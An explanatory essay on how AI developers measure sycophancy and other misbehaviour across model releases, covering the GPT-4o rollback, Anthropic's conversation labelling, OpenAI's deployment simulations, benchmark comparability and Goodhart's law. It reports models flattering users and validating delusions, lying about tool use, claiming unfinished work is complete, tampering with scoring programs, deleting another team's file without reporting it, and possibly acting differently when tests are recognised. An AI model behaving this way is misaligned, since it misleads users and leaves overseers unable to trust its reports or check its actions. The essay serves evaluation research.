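### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had most of these signals when it decided to release its sycophantic update of GPT-4o. The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, the chatbot's memory and more recent data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A week after the launch, OpenAI said it believed, as an early assessment, that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

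Engineers had built many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that in the A/B test that followed, users preferred answers from a version called HH and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts to check things like mathematics, coding and personality, also generally looked good.

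The only warning before launch came from staff who had spent time talking to the model. According to OpenAI, some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Employees gave Hill and Valentino-DeVries a more specific account, in which the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and validate users, and set up an internal channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, OpenAI launched the update because the users who had tried it liked it.

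The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained almost immediately. When one of them mockingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". OpenAI monitored usage and feedback over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the chatbot's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours. The response was quick, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

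### What would have warned OpenAI in time

A sycophancy test before launch would probably have caught the problem. OpenAI had researchers working on related issues, such as emotional reliance, but its pre-release checks did not include a sycophancy test. Such tests already existed, including one Anthropic had developed in 2022.

OpenAI could also have labelled replies from the A/B test it was already running, as it did a few months later for GPT-5. In April, the labels could have shown that the users who preferred HH were also receiving more flattery.

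In either case, the result would have depended on which older model OpenAI chose for comparison. HH replaced GG, a version from late March. After HH launched, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, which would include GG. A test of HH against GG would therefore have measured only the latest part of the increase. A version from before March would have been a better baseline. OpenAI did not go back that far because it wanted to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

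An earlier sign came in March, when Altman and other leaders received emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked staff to look into it. But the company's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, not yet for psychological distress. A handful of emails can't establish how common such conversations are, because most people who have them never write to the company. Labelling a random sample of conversations each month could have shown how common they were and whether they became more common after each update.

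After the rollback, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception or personality, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B results look good.

### Labels on 1.5 million Claude conversations

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic applied this kind of labelling to 1,499,397 conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", which could leave someone with false beliefs, or with judgements or actions that don't fit their values. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first removed largely irrelevant conversations, such as requests for coding help. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the remaining 110,233 from none to severe on three kinds of disempowerment potential. The table gives the rates from the paper and from Anthropic's accompanying summary.

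| Kind of potential | What a severe case looks like | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude confirms a delusion or presents invented information as fact | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | The user systematically relies on Claude for moral judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

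Severe reality distortion potential, the most common severe kind, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of them. At least moderate potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software.

Reality distortion is the closest of the three to evaluator manipulation. It usually happened when Claude sycophantically validated a user's claims, for example by answering "CONFIRMED" to a story of persecution, and much less often when Claude invented facts. The other two kinds depend more on what the user asks for. A user who has Claude write every message to a partner may be getting good messages, so a high rating isn't necessarily a mistake.

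The 0.076% figure is rough. In a check on 50 conversations, Opus chose the same level as a human labeller 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. That is good enough for comparing broad groups, but counts of rare categories are very sensitive to errors. If Opus had wrongly rated just 1% of the 110,233 conversations as severe reality distortion, those errors alone would account for about 1,100 of the roughly 1,140 cases the study found. A check on 50 conversations cannot rule out an error rate that low. In a separate test, the first filter also removed about 12% of the conversations that Opus would have rated moderate or severe.

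Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the potential harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations there were signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% there were signs of actions that conflicted with the user's values. Both figures are probably underestimates, because people who regret following advice seldom return to the same conversation to say so.

### A rise among rated conversations

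Sharma and colleagues studied the trend in conversations that users had rated, because Anthropic keeps these longer than ordinary conversations. They sampled 563,612 of them from October 2024 to November 2025, about 43,000 from each month except the last. The same grader model labelled all of them with the same instructions, so a change of grader cannot explain the trend.

Moderate or severe potential became more common over the period, rising sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10% of rated conversations. Signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs rose to about 1% by August and then partly declined. These rates are not comparable with those from the December sample because people tend to rate conversations that seem especially good or bad.

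One explanation for the rise is that people brought more personal topics to Claude. Sharma and colleagues found that the six topics with the most disempowerment potential all became more common, but the rates also rose within those topics, so the change in topics cannot account for the whole increase. This test is fairly coarse, however, because it doesn't detect changes within a topic. Users discussing mental health, for instance, might have moved from asking about poor sleep to describing a crisis.

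The mix of people leaving ratings may also have changed. As models improve, fewer users have reason to complain about broken code, so personal conversations make up a larger share of rated conversations. The share of ratings that were thumbs-up did rise, from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later. But if only complaints had declined, while the numbers of thumbs-up ratings and flagged conversations stayed the same, a flagged rate of 4% would have risen only to about 4.4% over that year. The thumbs-up share grew by just 2.2 percentage points between May and July 2025, when the sharp increase began. Fewer complaints are therefore unlikely to explain the June increase on their own. The researchers could not test whether the mix of people leaving ratings had changed in other ways.

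Users may have become more willing to tell Claude about their troubles. Signs of vulnerability, such as isolation or acute distress, increased more than the other risk factors the researchers tracked, and moderate vulnerability reached about 4% of rated conversations by November 2025. If users were only disclosing more, the grader would label more of them vulnerable even though they were no worse off, and Claude would have more opportunities to validate a mistaken belief. The data could not separate greater disclosure from a change in who left ratings.

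The last possible explanation is a change in the models themselves. The increase began around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it continued over several months, so Sharma and colleagues doubt that the releases fully explain it. A new model might also attract different users or change how existing users behave, which would spread its effect over time. Comparing models within the same month would help only a little, since people choose different models for different purposes. A better test would be to assign users to models at random, or to have an old and a new model answer the same recorded conversations.

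Anthropic reports that sycophancy has been declining across generations of Claude. This can be true even if the rise in flagged conversations is real. Suppose a model validates a mistaken belief in 20% of risky conversations and its successor does so in 15%. If risky conversations grow from 5% to 10% of the total, harmful validation would still rise from 1% to 1.5% of all conversations, even though the newer model is less sycophantic.

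### What users liked and what they regretted

Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average rated conversation. This was true of all three kinds of potential and consistent across topics. It suggests that a developer who trained on these ratings would reward the behaviour.

Timing may exaggerate the difference, because flagged conversations and thumbs-up ratings both became more common during the year. Suppose 2% of conversations were flagged in the first half, when users approved 76% of all conversations, and 6% in the second half, when they approved 83%. Even if users approved flagged and unflagged conversations at the same rate within each half, the flagged ones would average 81.3% approval over the year, compared with 79.5% for all conversations. Comparing flagged and unflagged conversations month by month would remove this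 effect.

The share of thumbs-up ratings fell well below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values, but stayed above average when users had adopted a false belief. This contrast partly reflects how Sharma and colleagues identified the cases. The signs of a distorted action often included regret, and someone who has just told Claude "you made me do stupid things" is unlikely to click thumbs-up. The signs of a distorted belief included remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", from people who had not discovered the mistake.

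Ratings can therefore reflect a harm only after the user has noticed it. This is a serious weakness in an indicator of evaluator manipulation, because a user the model has misled looks the same in the data as a satisfied one. The endorsement gap requires a second judgement for the same reason.

The users' preference does not necessarily carry over into training. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial conversations designed to draw out disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and selected those the reward model scored highest. This selection barely changed the share of disempowering replies. The reward model did not strongly favour them, as raw ratings might have, but it did not reliably discourage them either. The model that graded the replies was noisy, and sometimes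 labelled two replies with the same advice differently because only one added that the decision was the user's.

### Sycophancy in personal guidance

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), published four months after the December sample, is more directly relevant to sycophancy. It found about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, out of a random sample of one million from March and April 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether Claude was willing to disagree, kept its position when challenged, praised in proportion to merit and spoke frankly.

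By this standard, Claude was sycophantic in 9% of all conversations, 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. Conversations about relationships made up 12% of the total but about a third of the sycophantic ones. Typically, Claude agreed with users that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only one side, or helped them read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

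Anthropic points to pushback as one cause of the higher sycophancy rate in conversations about relationships. Users challenged Claude in 21% of these conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas, and Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback but only 9% of those without. However, at those rates, raising the frequency of pushback from 15% to 21% would add only about half a percentage point to the sycophancy rate, while the rate for relationship conversations is 16 points above the overall rate. Either pushback has a much stronger effect in conversations about relationships, or most of the difference comes from something else, such as the one-sided stories people tell.

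Anthropic used the patterns it found to write artificial relationship conversations for training its next models. It then tested those models on real conversations that users had shared through the feedback button and in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic. Each model had to continue the conversation as if the earlier replies were its own. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship guidance and also improved in other areas.

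Anthropic does not claim that the new training data caused the improvement, since much else changed between the two models. The test may also make the newer model look better than it is, because it consists of situations that earlier models handled badly and may miss weaknesses specific to Opus 4.7. Labelling a new random sample of Opus 4.7's conversations would show how often it is sycophantic in ordinary use, but a fair comparison with the 9% would require similar topics and users.

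### When offline tests and real use disagree

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports results from both an offline test and an online measurement of emotional reliance, meaning replies that encourage an unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. The offline test uses difficult and typically very long conversations that already contain bad replies from earlier models. The online measurement estimates how often undesired replies occur among real users in an A/B test.

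GPT-5.1 Thinking's offline score fell slightly from its predecessor's 0.812 to 0.785 (higher is better), but the online measurement showed an improvement with high statistical confidence. Both results could be correct, because a model can get worse in the hardest conversations while improving in typical ones. For GPT-5.1 Instant, both measurements suggested a decline from the October version of GPT-5 Instant. The offline score fell from 0.986 to 0.945, while the online result had low statistical confidence. OpenAI said it was investigating further.

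Online measurements are often uncertain because undesired replies are rare and A/B tests are fairly small. If 9% of a model's conversations are sycophantic, a developer needs roughly 800 conversations from each of two models to have a good chance of detecting a 50% increase. If a problem occurs in 0.076% of conversations, the developer needs about 100,000 from each. A/B tests are therefore better at catching a rise in everyday flattery than in replies that validate delusions. For rare harms, developers have to rely on difficult offline tests before launch and much larger samples afterwards.

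OpenAI also reported in October 2025 that an estimated 0.07% of users showed signs of psychosis or mania in any given week and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, according to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*. The first figure is equivalent to 560,000 people out of 800 million weekly users.

The 0.07% is close to the rate of severe reality distortion potential in Claude conversations, but OpenAI counted people with signs of illness, regardless of how ChatGPT replied, while Sharma and colleagues counted conversations in which Claude's replies could distort someone's beliefs. OpenAI's figure could rise because more people who are unwell start using ChatGPT. To detect a change in the model's behaviour, OpenAI would have to report how often ChatGPT goes along with these users' delusions, separately for each release.

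## Keeping measurements comparable over time

If a sycophancy test gives 6% for one release and 9% for the next, we can conclude that the newer model is more sycophantic only if the measurement stayed the same, but usually something about it has changed.

| What can change | How it can move the score |
|---|---|
| Prompts | A new batch has more questions about relationships |
| Users | A cheaper plan attracts people who want different things from the assistant |
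| Raters | The developer hires new people, or the old ones become harder to impress |
| Grader model | The new grader counts mild praise that the old one ignored |
| System prompt (the standing instructions) | Someone adds a line asking for frank answers |
| Reasoning effort (how long the model thinks before answering) | The old model ran on a low setting and the new one on a high setting |
| The model behind a name | The developer updates the older model without renaming it, then uses it as the baseline |
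| The test | Most models now get top marks, so the developer writes a harder test |

A new system prompt or effort setting can make the assistant itself more sycophantic, and users will notice. It still matters whether a rise in sycophancy came from one of these changes or from a new model, because a developer can rewrite a system prompt in minutes, but fixing the model means retraining it.

OpenAI's system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models, contain many such changes. They show older models' scores beside the new ones, but OpenAI notes that the older models' scores come from their latest versions and may differ from those published at launch. In April 2026 it recomputed its earlier HealthBench results because it had updated the test's software. By then it had also replaced its test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safety training)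 with a harder one and, because of grading problems, dropped two tests of how well a monitor can follow a model's reasoning.

In May, OpenAI merged its "hate" and "harassment" tests under the name "hate", and renamed "violence" as "gore". The change from "violence" to "gore" is harmless, but the new "hate" scores aren't comparable with the old ones because the test now covers harassment too. Scores can also be misleading when the test hasn't changed. In April, GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 on hate, down from 0.943 for GPT-5.4. OpenAI investigated and found that the low score was caused by requests to translate offensive text, which its policies allow.

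OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing these changes, but readers can't make the series comparable again without the old and new figures for the same model. Reasoning effort is easier to handle because OpenAI published curves in July showing how results change with effort, so readers can compare two models at the same setting.

### Rescoring old answers

Suppose a developer tests release A with one grader model and finds a sycophancy rate of 6%, then tests release B with a newer grader and finds 9%. The developer kept A's answers, so it regrades them with the newer grader and gets 8%.

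change due to the grader = 8% − 6% = 2 points

change due to the model = 9% − 8% = 1 point

The model accounts for only one point of the three-point increase. A developer without the stored answers would have reported that sycophancy had risen by half.

The developer can also run the old grader on B's answers. If that gives 7%, both graders show a difference of one percentage point between the models. If it gives 6%, the old grader shows no difference. In that case, B may flatter people in a way that the old grader misses, or the new grader may flag something harmless in B's style. Someone would have to read the answers the graders disagree on to find out.

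Rescoring requires keeping the full answers, prompts, settings and exact model versions, because companies eventually withdraw old models and nobody can regenerate the answers after that. A grader can also change while keeping the same name, so rescoring a few hundred stored answers at every release is worthwhile, even when the developer believes the grader is the same.

### Replacing a test without losing the series

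When a test becomes too easy, the simplest way to continue the series is to run the old and new tests side by side for several releases. Suppose three releases score 10%, 8% and 6% on an old sycophancy test, and 40%, 34% and 28% on a new one. A 3-point difference on the new test corresponds to a 1-point difference on the old one, a ratio that could not be calculated from a single release. If a fourth release takes only the new test and scores 37%, that corresponds to 9% on the old one.

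Such a link can break. OpenAI reports scores on both HealthBench and HealthBench Professional, a newer test of how well models help clinicians. These are the scores after OpenAI's adjustment for length.

| Release | HealthBench | HealthBench Professional | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.7 | 46.2 | 11.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.9 | 39.6 | 11.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.8 | 45.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.0 | 48.1 | 5.9 |
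| GPT-5.5 | 56.5 | 51.8 | 4.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0 | 60.5 | −3.5 |

Scores on the two tests moved almost in step for three releases. Anyone who had linked the tests at that point and then dropped HealthBench would have estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's HealthBench score at about 72, when the actual score was 57. The older test may have reached its ceiling, or the models may have improved mainly at clinicians' tasks. Either way, three releases of close agreement did not justify dropping the older test.

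A more precise method is to keep some of the old questions in the new test and apply item response theory, which exam boards use to compare candidates who sat different papers. It gives each model a tendency and each question a resistance:

probability of a sycophantic answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(model's tendency − question's resistance))

Suppose release A has a tendency of 0 and the old questions all have a resistance of 2, so A gives sycophantic answers to 12% of them. Release B gives sycophantic answers to 27% of the new questions and 12% of the old questions that the developer kept. B's tendency is therefore also 0, and its higher rate on the new questions arises because they have a resistance of 1 and provoke flattery more easily.

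This works only if the shared questions still measure sycophancy the way they used to. If B's developer had trained B on them, B would look less sycophantic than it is. The formula also assumes a single underlying tendency, so each kind of sycophancy needs its own scale.

When two releases can answer the same prompts, the tester should compare them prompt by prompt. Suppose release A flatters the user on 12 of 200 prompts and release B on 18, including all of A's 12. The releases differ on only six prompts, and B is worse on all six. If changes in either direction were equally likely, the chance of all six going the same way would be 1 in 32. If the tester instead treated the results as two unrelated samples, the calculated probability of a difference this large arising by chance would be about 1 in 4.

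OpenAI used the McNemar test to compare GPT-5.5 Instant with GPT-5.3 Instant. The newer model's score fell by 7.7 points on hate and 5.1 points on sexual content, but only the second fall was statistically significant. The size of a fall is a poor guide to the strength of the evidence, which depends on how many prompts changed result and in which direction.

### Answering real conversations again

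A fixed set of prompts gradually stops resembling what people ask. Resampling avoids this by having a new model answer recent conversations that people had with the old one. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues explain how OpenAI does this.

OpenAI takes a random sample of ChatGPT conversations from users who allow it to use their data, and removes identifying information. It cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages and has the unreleased model write the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and a grader model measures how often the known kinds occur. OpenAI uses these rates as forecasts, then checks them after the release by running the same grader on real conversations with the new model.

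The researchers tested this on about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5-series models, from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. GPT-5.4 was already in use when they fixed their main forecasts for it, but they had not yet looked at the real rates. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

The simulation could be compared with OpenAI's older test, which consists of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, for nine kinds of prohibited content. Real rates of such content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of them and the older test in seven. Eight of the 13 changes were increases, and the simulation predicted seven of these correctly and the older test five.

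In all seven cases, the simulated increase was smaller than the real one. Hateful content rose from 11.4 to 38.0 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, while the simulated rate rose from 12.2 to 20.2. Some shortfall is likely when cases are selected for their large real changes. Still, a developer who sees a moderate increase in a simulation should allow for a larger one after release.

Sycophancy was not among the 20 categories, but several others involve misleading or manipulating the user. The table shows rates per 100,000 replies.

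| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Claiming unfinished work is complete | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools was very accurate and would have given OpenAI warning of a threefold rise. But the forecasts for fabricated facts, emotional reliance and calculator hacking were below GPT-5.2's real rates, and all three behaviours became more common. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21 for calculator hacking, in which the model uses the web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something.

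Across all 20 categories, the forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave the same as GPT-5.2. That assumption is often accurate, but it can never be used to predict a change. The forecasts did better in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

### The gap between real and resampled replies

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer its own real conversations again. Because the model and the conversations were the same, a perfect simulation would have reproduced the real rates, apart from chance. The simulated rates differed from the real ones, and this gap accounted for most of the largest errors. Without it, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5.

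The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the replies and ChatGPT's own. OpenAI has since fixed that software. Problems with tools are harder to fix, because the same web search may return different results a few weeks later.

OpenAI now reduces the effect of this gap by comparing the simulated rate for one model with the simulated rate for another. If the simulation missed half the cases for both models, real rates of 100 and 150 would appear as 50 and 75, and the newer model's rate would still be 1.5 times the older model's. In its July document, OpenAI used this method to predict that GPT-5.6 Sol would claim unfinished work was complete about 30% less often than GPT-5.5, and conceal uncertainty 10% less often.

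The method fails if the simulation distorts one model's behaviour more than the other's. When OpenAI resampled GPT-5.5 on its own conversations, the median error for misaligned behaviour was a factor of 1.5, and several errors were too large to be due to chance. A predicted fall of 10% is small by comparison, so it is weak evidence of a real change unless the simulation distorted both models' behaviour almost equally.

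The simulation also changes. By July, OpenAI had altered it so much that the company could not fairly check its April forecasts for GPT-5.5. Running the old and new versions on the same release would have avoided this problem.

OpenAI's tests of simulated coding work have the same problem. A second model simulates tool responses, and a judge model tries to tell the real record from the simulated one. In April the judge was GPT-5.4, which picked the real record 52.5% of the time, slightly better than chance. In July the judge was GPT-5.6 Sol, which picked it 58% of the time. The rate may have risen because the simulation became less realistic or because the new judge was better at detecting it.

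Usage also changes, and may have changed among the people who use and rate Claude. Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical category, rates varied more during a single model's lifetime than from one model to the next, partly because system prompts changed. They suggest sampling only the most recent conversations.

Newer models may be better at recognising tests, which could raise their scores without any improvement in ordinary use. Resampling also helps with this problem, as GPT-5.2 classified only 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and at least 98.9% of conventional tests.

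Resampling can miss gradual flattery because the new model writes only one reply, after earlier replies from its predecessor. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' test can miss it too. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the experiments could not measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. This limit matters less for sycophancy, which is far more common than anything in the table above.

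Outside researchers don't have ChatGPT's recent conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data, and identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time. They are accurate enough for a rough outside check on a company's claims, but not to detect small changes.

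### Human raters change as well

People can be weakly committed to their own verdicts. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people chose the better of two AI answers and then explained their choice. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Participants did not object to 91% of these 200 swaps. One participant chose a sensible explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then, after the swap, praised the other answer as "specific and accurate", although it described Lucifer as a planet.

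Some participants may have noticed and kept quiet, since 40% showed some sign of awareness. The page also didn't let them look at both answers again. The experiment did not follow raters over time, but it suggests that a new page layout or new instructions could change approval rates for the same answers.

The usual checks could easily miss such a change. When Wu reversed 10% of the preferences used to train a reward model, the model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Switching to AI judges would not remove the problem. Wu tested 15, and most corrected a user who calmly misstated the judge's choice. But under explicit pressure to change its verdict, the typical judge gave way about 91% of the time.

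Reading AI text also changes how people rate it. A rater who has seen thousands of chatbot answers may stop being impressed by confident summaries and stock compliments, or may come to expect polish and mark plain answers down. Arena's visitors, for instance, came to rate unchanged models more harshly.

Each round of an audit should include stored answers from earlier releases, because raters' standards can change between rounds. Suppose raters approved 40% of an old release's wrong answers in January. In June, they approve 34% of those same answers and 36% of a new release's wrong answers to equally hard questions. The new release looks less misleading if its 36% is compared with January's 40%, but it is two percentage points more misleading when the June raters judge both releases.

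Testers can also show the stored answers to newly hired raters. If the new raters approve 40% and the experienced raters approve 34%, practice has probably made the experienced group stricter. But stored answers eventually look dated, so testers should replace a few at a time and keep the rest for comparison with earlier rounds.

### One outside test for many companies

Each company uses its own prompts, graders and definitions, so scores published by different companies are even harder to compare. An outside tester can give every company's models the same test. The security start-up Gray Swan does this with its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, which uses 17 benchmarks with private questions. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Gray Swan pays for this public testing itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

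One benchmark measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores them. In another case that Faisal describes, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion. The benchmark's score is the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios.

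Among the 20 models, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, at 62.8%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, down from 14.1% for Claude Opus 5. Because the models shared the same scenarios, these large differences are informative, both between companies and between releases. The margin of error for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences, such as the 0.3 points between GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, don't show which model cheats less.

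The scores also don't estimate how often users will encounter cheating, because the 25 scenarios are not a random sample of what people ask agents to do. They don't measure flattery either, which Gray Swan covers in a separate sycophancy benchmark.

Combining these figures with those from other tests would be a mistake. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports that in July the UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%. The institute used cybersecurity tasks, its own definition of cheating, and an automated monitor that could miss cases. Comparing its 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol with Gray Swan's 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra therefore would not show that OpenAI almost eliminated cheating in a few months.

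Choices about how to test models and what to count can affect the measured cheating rate more than the model does. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on cybersecurity tasks and found cheating in 37.1% of successful runs. An earlier audit by NIST, the US standards agency, found cheating in 0.3% of records from a similar benchmark. The two figures cover different models and count different things, and NIST says its results reflect what its current tool detects and are not absolute claims about any model. Kouremetis also reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5% just by giving the models stricter instructions.

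The tracker is too new to show a long trend. Gray Swan publishes measurement dates and a log of changes, which will help with later comparisons. It has already issued a version 2.0 of another benchmark and may also revise the cheating test. If it does, it will need to run some older models on the new version so that scores stay comparable. Gray Swan or the institute would also have to give GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra the same test to find out how much OpenAI's models have improved since July.

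## How an indicator stops working once models are trained against it

A test can lose its meaning without changing, because developers who see a bad score will train the next model to score better. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He was writing about monetary policy, but the idea, now known as Goodhart's law, applies to any measure used as a target.

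Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which a measure and its goal come apart.

- **Regressional.** The measure is the goal plus some noise, so choosing high scores also means choosing lucky ones. The answers a reward model rates highest are partly the best answers and partly the most overrated. This happens with any inexact measure.
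- **Extremal.** The measure tracks the goal over the usual range but not beyond it. Among typical assistants, those that agree less with users may have better judgement, but an assistant trained until it almost never agrees will contradict users who are right.
- **Causal.** Somebody changes the measure without changing what it used to reflect. If careful answers tend to cite sources, citations predict correctness. Training a model to add citations to every answer may raise evaluators' approval while leaving accuracy where it was.
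- **Adversarial.** Someone with a different goal acts on their knowledge of the measure. A model might be frank only in conversations that look like sycophancy tests. A company's staff might do something similar by writing an easier test when their launch depends on the score.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart, because behaviour changes sharply once optimisation moves beyond familiar conditions. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the damage also depends on how often the measure makes extreme errors. Pushing the score too far is merely useless if these errors are rare enough, but it can make the real outcome worse if they are common.

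A sycophancy score can improve without the model becoming less sycophantic. This can happen if the developer trains on the test or on very similar prompts, chooses the candidate model with the best score, or lets test questions leak into the training data, or if the model recognises the test.

### Training past the turning point

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when optimisation keeps raising a reward model's score. A large reward model stood in for human judgement, so they could get a "true" score for any answer. They trained smaller reward models to imitate the large one, then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. They used two methods: reinforcement learning, and sampling many answers and keeping the one that the small reward model scored highest.

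The small models' scores kept rising, while the true score rose, peaked and then fell. When the researchers picked the best of n answers, the true score followed this formula:

true gain = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the original model would typically write, and it grows slowly with n. α describes how quickly quality improves at first, and β how quickly the reward model's flaws cancel the improvement. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, picking the best of about 150 answers gives a d of 2 and a true gain of 1. Picking from about 22,000 raises d to 3 but lowers the true gain to 0.75, even though the reward model scores the chosen answers higher.

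Larger reward models and more training data reduced the gap between a language model's score and its true quality. The size of the language model made little difference to this gap, which is mildly reassuring about future generations, but Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes.

Gao and colleagues' experiment also leaves out evaluator manipulation, because it treated the large reward model's scores as correct by definition. They acknowledge that real labellers sometimes choose answers that only appear to be what they want.

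More feedback allows more optimisation, but with steeply diminishing returns. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and up to 300,000 comparisons, and found that the best achievable improvement grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By that rule, a developer with 1,000 comparisons would need about a trillion to double the improvement. Developers are therefore unlikely to solve the problem just by buying more comparisons.

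### Training on a model evaluator's approval

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, give a clear example of an evaluator's approval diverging from correctness. They trained a small Qwen model on school mathematics problems without using the correct answers. After each solution, the same model acted as the evaluator and was asked, "Is the answer correct?" The reward increased with the probability it gave to "Yes".

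At first, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost matching that of a model trained on the right answers. But when Rentschler and Roberts continued training for much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions filled with empty assurances that the answer had to be correct, and some repeated the final answer over and over.

Averaging the verdicts of four different models did not prevent the collapse, because the trained model found wrong solutions that most of the four approved. Giving the evaluator the right answers to 10% of the problems kept accuracy stable, and with answers to 1%, accuracy declined only slightly.

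This is encouraging, because developers can often verify 1% of answers. However, the experiment used small models and problems with a single numerical answer. Developers have no known answers to mix in when the task is giving advice about a quarrel.

### Choosing the luckiest candidate

A developer can get a misleading score without training on the test at all. Suppose it builds ten candidate models, and each one flatters users on exactly 6% of prompts. It tests each candidate on a fresh set of about 560 prompts, which gives a standard error of one percentage point, and releases the one with the lowest score. The lowest of ten such readings is on average 1.54 standard errors below the true rate:

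expected lowest reading = 6% − 1.54 × 1 point ≈ 4.5%

If the previous model had also scored 6%, the developer would report that sycophancy had fallen by a quarter, even though nothing had changed. Retesting the chosen model on new prompts would give 6% on average.

A developer that always chose from ten candidates would understate every release by about the same amount, so the trend would still be accurate. But if it went from ten candidates to 100, the lowest reading would fall to about 3.5%, and the series would show an improvement that came only from testing more models.

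Selection is still worthwhile when the candidates really differ. Gao and colleagues show how much of the apparent improvement to expect in reality if both the true differences and the noise follow bell curves:

real share = variance of true rates / (variance of true rates + variance of noise)

If the candidates' true rates also vary around 6% with a standard deviation of one point, half of the chosen model's apparent advantage over the typical candidate is real. On average, the chosen model would score 3.8% and have a true rate of 4.9%.

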